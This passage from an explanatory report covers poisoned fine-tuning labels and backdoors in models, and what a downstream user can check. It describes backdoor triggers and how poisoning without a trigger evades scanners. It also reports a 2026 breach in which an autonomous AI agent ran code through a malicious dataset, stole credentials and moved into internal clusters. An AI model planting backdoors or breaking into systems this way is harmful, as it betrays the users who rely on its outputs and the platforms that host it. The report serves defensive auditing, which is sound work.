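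### From task A's labels to task B's accuracy

None of these studies poisons only the labels of one task, fine-tunes the whole backbone on them and then measures accuracy on a different task. The experiments with mislabelled pre-training data do measure performance on later tasks, but their wrong labels were mostly random and were introduced before the backbone had learned anything. The repair of GPT-4o with health advice follows the right order, but its tests measured misalignment and insecure code, not whether the health advice got worse.

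A direct experiment would fine-tune all the weights of the same pre-trained image model on task A, once with clean labels and once with poisoned ones, and compare the two checkpoints on task B. A third checkpoint, trained with the same number of labels flipped at random, would show whether any damage came from the attacker's choices or merely from the number of mistakes. The experiment would train each checkpoint on task B three times, once with only a new head, once with LoRA and once with all weights.

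The differences could be small. With 10,000 test images and accuracy near 90%, a single measurement has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, before counting variation between training runs. The experiment would therefore need several runs of each combination. It would also need results for each class, since a targeted error may hardly change the average accuracy.

A backdoor is also hard to measure on task B because the attacker's target class may no longer exist. Suppose the hospital group's poisoned labels taught its model to label any X-ray with a certain mark as normal. The laboratory's new head has no class for normal chests. If the mark still gives an image the features of a healthy chest, the head will assign the image to whichever of its classes has the most similar features, perhaps "no fracture". The researcher would have to add the mark to fracture scans and compare how it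 changes the predictions of models built from the clean and poisoned checkpoints.

Training on FLIP's flipped labels produces gradients similar to those of an ordinary backdoor, so a FLIP backdoor would probably fade much as BadNets did. It might fade faster, since labels alone reproduce those gradients only approximately. Either way, the backdoor's effect on the features would fade only if the laboratory trained more than a new head.

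## What a user of downloaded weights can check

The university laboratory wants to know whether the chest X-ray labels were correct before it builds a fracture model on the hospital group's checkpoint. Four parties handle the model or its data, and most of the evidence about the labels is gone before the laboratory receives the checkpoint.

| Party | What it can inspect | What it usually passes on |
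|---|---|---|
| Base developer | Pre-training data, training code, weights | Weights and a description |
| Labelling firm | X-rays, each annotator's answers | One label per X-ray |
| Hospital group | X-rays, labels, base weights, its own training run | Fine-tuned weights |
| University laboratory | Fine-tuned weights, its own fracture scans | – |

The labelling firm knows who supplied each label. Suppose 20 annotators label 500 X-rays each, and one of them flips 300 labels. That is 3% of the 10,000 labels but 60% of that annotator's. A radiologist who rechecked 20 X-rays per annotator, or 400 in all, should find about 12 errors from the dishonest annotator and few from anyone else. If the firm delivers the labels without saying who supplied them, the hospital group has to look for 300 errors scattered among 10,000 labels.

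The hospital group can still search for the poisoned labels. The prototype audit described earlier needs only the images, the labels and a base model that never trained on those labels, and the group has all three. The laboratory usually has neither the X-rays nor the labels, and the hospital group may be unable to share patient records. Downloading the base model would not help, because the laboratory could compute clean features only for its own images.

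### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so a user can compare hashes to confirm that two files are identical. A digital signature also identifies the publisher, who signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone can then verify the signature with the matching public key.

OpenSSF, a foundation that works on the security of open-source software, offers a tool called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) for signing models of any size or format. As NVIDIA explains for the models in its own catalogue, an OMS signature is a separate bundle that lists the hash of every file in the model. The user checks that the files match the bundle and that the signer is the one they expect. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes this procedure. According to IBM's *Signature verification*, for example, users of its Granite models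 should look for a particular IBM email address, though IBM still describes the feature as experimental. Checking the signer's identity matters because the OMS tool also accepts self-signed certificates, which anyone can create under any name.

If the hospital group signs its checkpoint, a valid signature shows the laboratory that someone with the group's key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. But the group signs after training, when the flipped labels have already affected the weights, so a poisoned checkpoint will also pass this check.

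The signature could include more information about the data. When OpenSSF announced the OMS specification, it listed training data sources among the details it hoped to add to the format. If an entry named the labelling firm, the laboratory would know whom to ask about the labels, but not whether they were correct.

### The July 2026 breach at Hugging Face

Signatures are more useful when someone breaks into the site that hosts a model. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system used a malicious dataset to run code on the servers of Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing models and datasets. It then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) and SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* both report that the company had found no evidence of tampering with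 public models.

There is therefore no sign that the breach altered any hosted weights, but these reports do not rule it out. Hugging Face was still investigating at the time. It said it had verified that its software supply chain was clean, but that check covered its container images and published packages, not the weights users had uploaded.

If the hospital group had signed its checkpoint with a key stored away from the download website, a laboratory that downloaded the file that month could have checked whether an intruder had replaced it. A hash on the same website would be weaker evidence, since anyone who could replace the weights might be able to replace the hash too.

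### Files that run code

In a February 2026 account of its research on backdoors, Microsoft distinguishes malicious code in a model's files from harmful behaviour in its weights. Merely loading some types of file can run an attacker's code. Formats that store only arrays of numbers and their descriptions, such as safetensors, are designed to prevent this, and malware scanners can search other formats for suspicious code. Neither measure protects against wrong labels, which change only the values of the weights.

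### What test scores can miss

The laboratory can also test the hospital group's classifier on a public set of chest X-rays with reliable labels. This should reveal a large drop in accuracy, but a targeted error may barely change the average, and the test set may not contain the affected cases. Suppose the model always misses a condition that appears in one X-ray out of 1,000. A random test set of 1,000 images has a 37% chance of containing no such X-ray. The laboratory would need about 20,000 random images to expect 20 examples of the condition. It could collect examples more efficiently if it knew which condition the attacker had targeted.

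The laboratory can run a more useful test by checking whether the checkpoint helps with fractures. It can fine-tune both the original base model and the hospital group's checkpoint on the same fracture scans, then compare them on new scans, including some from another hospital. If the checkpoint does no better, the laboratory can use the base model and avoid the X-ray labels. Even if the checkpoint does better, it may still be damaged, because correct labels might have helped more and ordinary scans would not reveal a backdoor.

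### Comparing the weights with the base model

With both sets of weights, the laboratory can also see what the hospital group's training changed. Write M for a weight matrix in the base model and M′ for the same matrix in the checkpoint. The change is

D = M′ − M

If D is zero for every matrix in the backbone and the backbone's other weights are also unchanged, the hospital group's labels cannot have affected the features. The laboratory can then discard the head and ignore those labels, though it still has to trust the base developer.

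If the hospital group merged a LoRA adapter with an inner dimension of 8 into the weights, D has at most 8 non-zero singular values, apart from rounding errors. Full fine-tuning usually produces many more. Dividing the size of D by the size of M for each matrix shows where the weights changed most.

This comparison can't show whether the changes are harmful. For that, the laboratory would need the same control as for features, a model fine-tuned in the same way on correct labels, and it can't create one without the X-rays. The comparison also requires the exact version of the base model. If the hospital group converted the weights to a less precise number format, small differences that training didn't cause could appear in every layer.

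### Searching language models for triggers

More advanced scanners look for signs of a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Microsoft developed one for language models with public weights. It relies partly on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor and reproduce fragments of them. Prompting a model with only the special tokens from its chat format can bring out these fragments, which sometimes include the trigger.

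The scanner collects such fragments, picks out suspicious strings and tests each one in a prompt. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output much more predictable. Parts of a trigger often work too, so the scanner does not have to recover the exact phrase. It returns a ranked list of candidates without training the model or computing gradients.

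Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, including some fine-tuned with LoRA. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected backdoors in 36 of 41 models (88%) when the trigger always produced the same response. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have a 25% chance of flagging none of the 13. When the backdoor produced insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, the scanner found a working trigger in most but not all of six models.

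The method may work less well when the trigger is a subject instead of a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by prompts with an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. The model generated 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and that one, a question about the title of the fourth book, would not have activated it. This tested only whether a trigger can be found in text the model has memorised, not Microsoft's whole scanner. But it is a bad sign for detecting label-only backdoors, because their triggers have to be features that ordinary inputs already contain.

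### Poisoning without a trigger

Many scanners work by trigger inversion, which means searching for an input that makes the model produce the attacker's output. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) notes that this cannot work if the attack has no trigger. Another scanner, BAIT, searches for the attacker's output instead. It assumes that a backdoored model will complete that output when given an ordinary prompt and the output's first token. This works only if the attacker's output is a fixed text, so it does not apply to a model that misclassifies film reviews or X-rays.

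*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studies an attack that makes a language model insert certain content whenever it performs a particular task. For example, the model might mention Guatemala whenever it writes a verse. The attacker adds 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples of the task to 1,000 correct examples of other tasks. The poisoned examples have ordinary instructions, so a dishonest writer assigned to answer them could have the same effect by changing only the answers.

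Their audit compares the outputs of the fine-tuned model and its base on 141 candidate tasks. If the two models give token i the probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ, and mᵢ is the average of the two, the difference between their predictions is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

½ Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ / mᵢ)

This measure is zero when the predictions are the same and grows as they differ more. The audit averages it over many prompts and keeps the three tasks with the largest differences.

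Correct fine-tuning also changes a model's predictions, so the audit then checks the models' written answers. It samples 90 per task from each model and raises an alarm if the same word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the base model's.

The table includes a separate test in which Sun and colleagues ran Microsoft's scanner on 18 models poisoned in this way. A detection by their own audit counts only if the audit also identifies the right task.

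| Method | Poisoning tested | Poisoned models detected | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Trigger phrase with a fixed response | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| Microsoft's scanner | Content inserted on one task | 0 of 18 | – |
| Sun and colleagues' audit | Content inserted on one task | 56 of 108 | 1 of 30 |
| Sun and colleagues' audit | Only attacks that succeed at least 60% of the time | 45 of 53 | – |

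Microsoft designed the scanner to find triggers, and these models have none, so its zero detections are expected. The audit does much better, but it depends on having the poisoned task among its candidates. When Sun and colleagues removed that task, the audit classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. It was also less accurate when the correct training data covered more of the candidate tasks. In a test on 12 models, it named the poisoned task eight times with 20 correct tasks in the training data, but at most twice with 40 or 100.

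Sun and colleagues also used the weights to compare the models' attention and hidden states, but these were no better than the outputs for finding the poisoned task.

This audit would probably miss flipped diagnoses. A model that wrongly calls an X-ray normal uses a word that the base model also uses, so there is no new phrase to find. In one of the experiments with verses, the audit missed a poisoned model that mentioned birds in 92% of its verses, because the base model sometimes wrote about birds too.

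When poisoning is rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose 100 of 10,000 published models were poisoned in the way that Sun and colleagues studied. At the rates in the table, their audit would flag about 52 of the poisoned models and 330 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only about one alarm in seven would be correct. A model that passed would have a 0.5% chance of being poisoned, down from 1% before the audit.

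### Backdoors that no practical test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that better scanners cannot solve the problem completely. In the paper, an attacker trains a classifier for a client and keeps a secret key. With the key, the attacker can reverse the classifier's answer on any input by changing the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one.

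Their first construction uses digital signatures, this time inside the model. It treats part of the input as a message m and another part as a possible signature z. If h is the original classifier, the backdoored one gives

h(m, z), unless z is a valid signature of m, in which case it gives the attacker's answer

Creating a valid signature requires the secret key. Someone without the key can test as many inputs as they like but has practically no chance of finding one on which the two classifiers differ. The proof relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. The construction works for any classifier, though someone who examined the weights might notice the part that checks signatures.

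The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a small network with one layer of random cosine features followed by a trained linear layer. The attacker trains the network correctly on the client's data but chooses the supposedly random weights so that adding the key to an input reverses the sign of every feature. Distinguishing these weights from random ones would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another type of network with one hidden layer, based on a different hardness assumption.

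These results don't show that poisoned labels are undetectable, because the attacker must control the training process or its random numbers, which an annotator does not. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that poisoning the data would probably leave detectable signs. Their second construction also doesn't cover a pre-trained transformer fine-tuned by gradient descent, and they leave open whether such a hidden backdoor could survive that kind of training.

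If the cryptographic assumptions hold, however, no scanner can certify that every model from an untrusted trainer is free of backdoors. The trainer could instead provide a cryptographic proof that it ran an agreed procedure on agreed data, with random numbers it could not choose. This could protect the laboratory from tampering by the hospital group, but not from mistakes in the data, because the hospital group could prove that it had trained correctly on the flipped labels.

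### What guidance and law require

The US National Security Agency and other agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom give detailed advice on training data in *AI Data Security* (2025). They recommend that organisations digitally sign the data they use for fine-tuning and RLHF, and log changes to it in a record that nobody can secretly rewrite. They also recommend that anyone who changes the data sign the new version.

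This is close to a record of who supplied the labels. If the hospital group treated each label as a change to the dataset, it would have every annotator's signature. But the guidance doesn't specify who should sign the original version, so a labelling firm could deliver all 10,000 labels under one company signature.

The NSA guidance also advises users to ask model developers to certify that their training data "did not contain any known compromised data". The hospital group could honestly certify this if it had not noticed the flipped labels.

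Another of its suggestions is to add enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples. In the earlier film studio example, this would do little unless the new reviews covered the same studio.

All of this guidance is voluntary. The US cybersecurity agency CISA only encourages organisations to review the advice in its *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US standards institute NIST also known as AI 100-2, classifies attacks on data and models and describes ways to reduce the risk, but sets no legal requirement. The 2025 list of major risks for language model applications from OWASP, a non-profit security organisation, includes data poisoning and supply chain weaknesses, and is also voluntary.

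Few of the legal duties in the European Union's AI Act would apply to ordinary fine-tuning. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their training data, including where it came from and how they prepared it. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies such a model generally becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original, and then has to document only the modification. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, and many open-source models are exempt from this documentation duty.

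The Act's rules for high-risk systems, which do not apply yet, require documentation of labelling procedures. A developer could describe those procedures without identifying who supplied any particular label.

None of these documents explicitly requires the hospital group to record who supplied each fine-tuning label or to give such a record to the laboratory. The laboratory could still ask for one, with code numbers in place of annotators' names, before using the checkpoint. To use the record, the laboratory would also need a radiologist with permission to recheck some of the X-rays.
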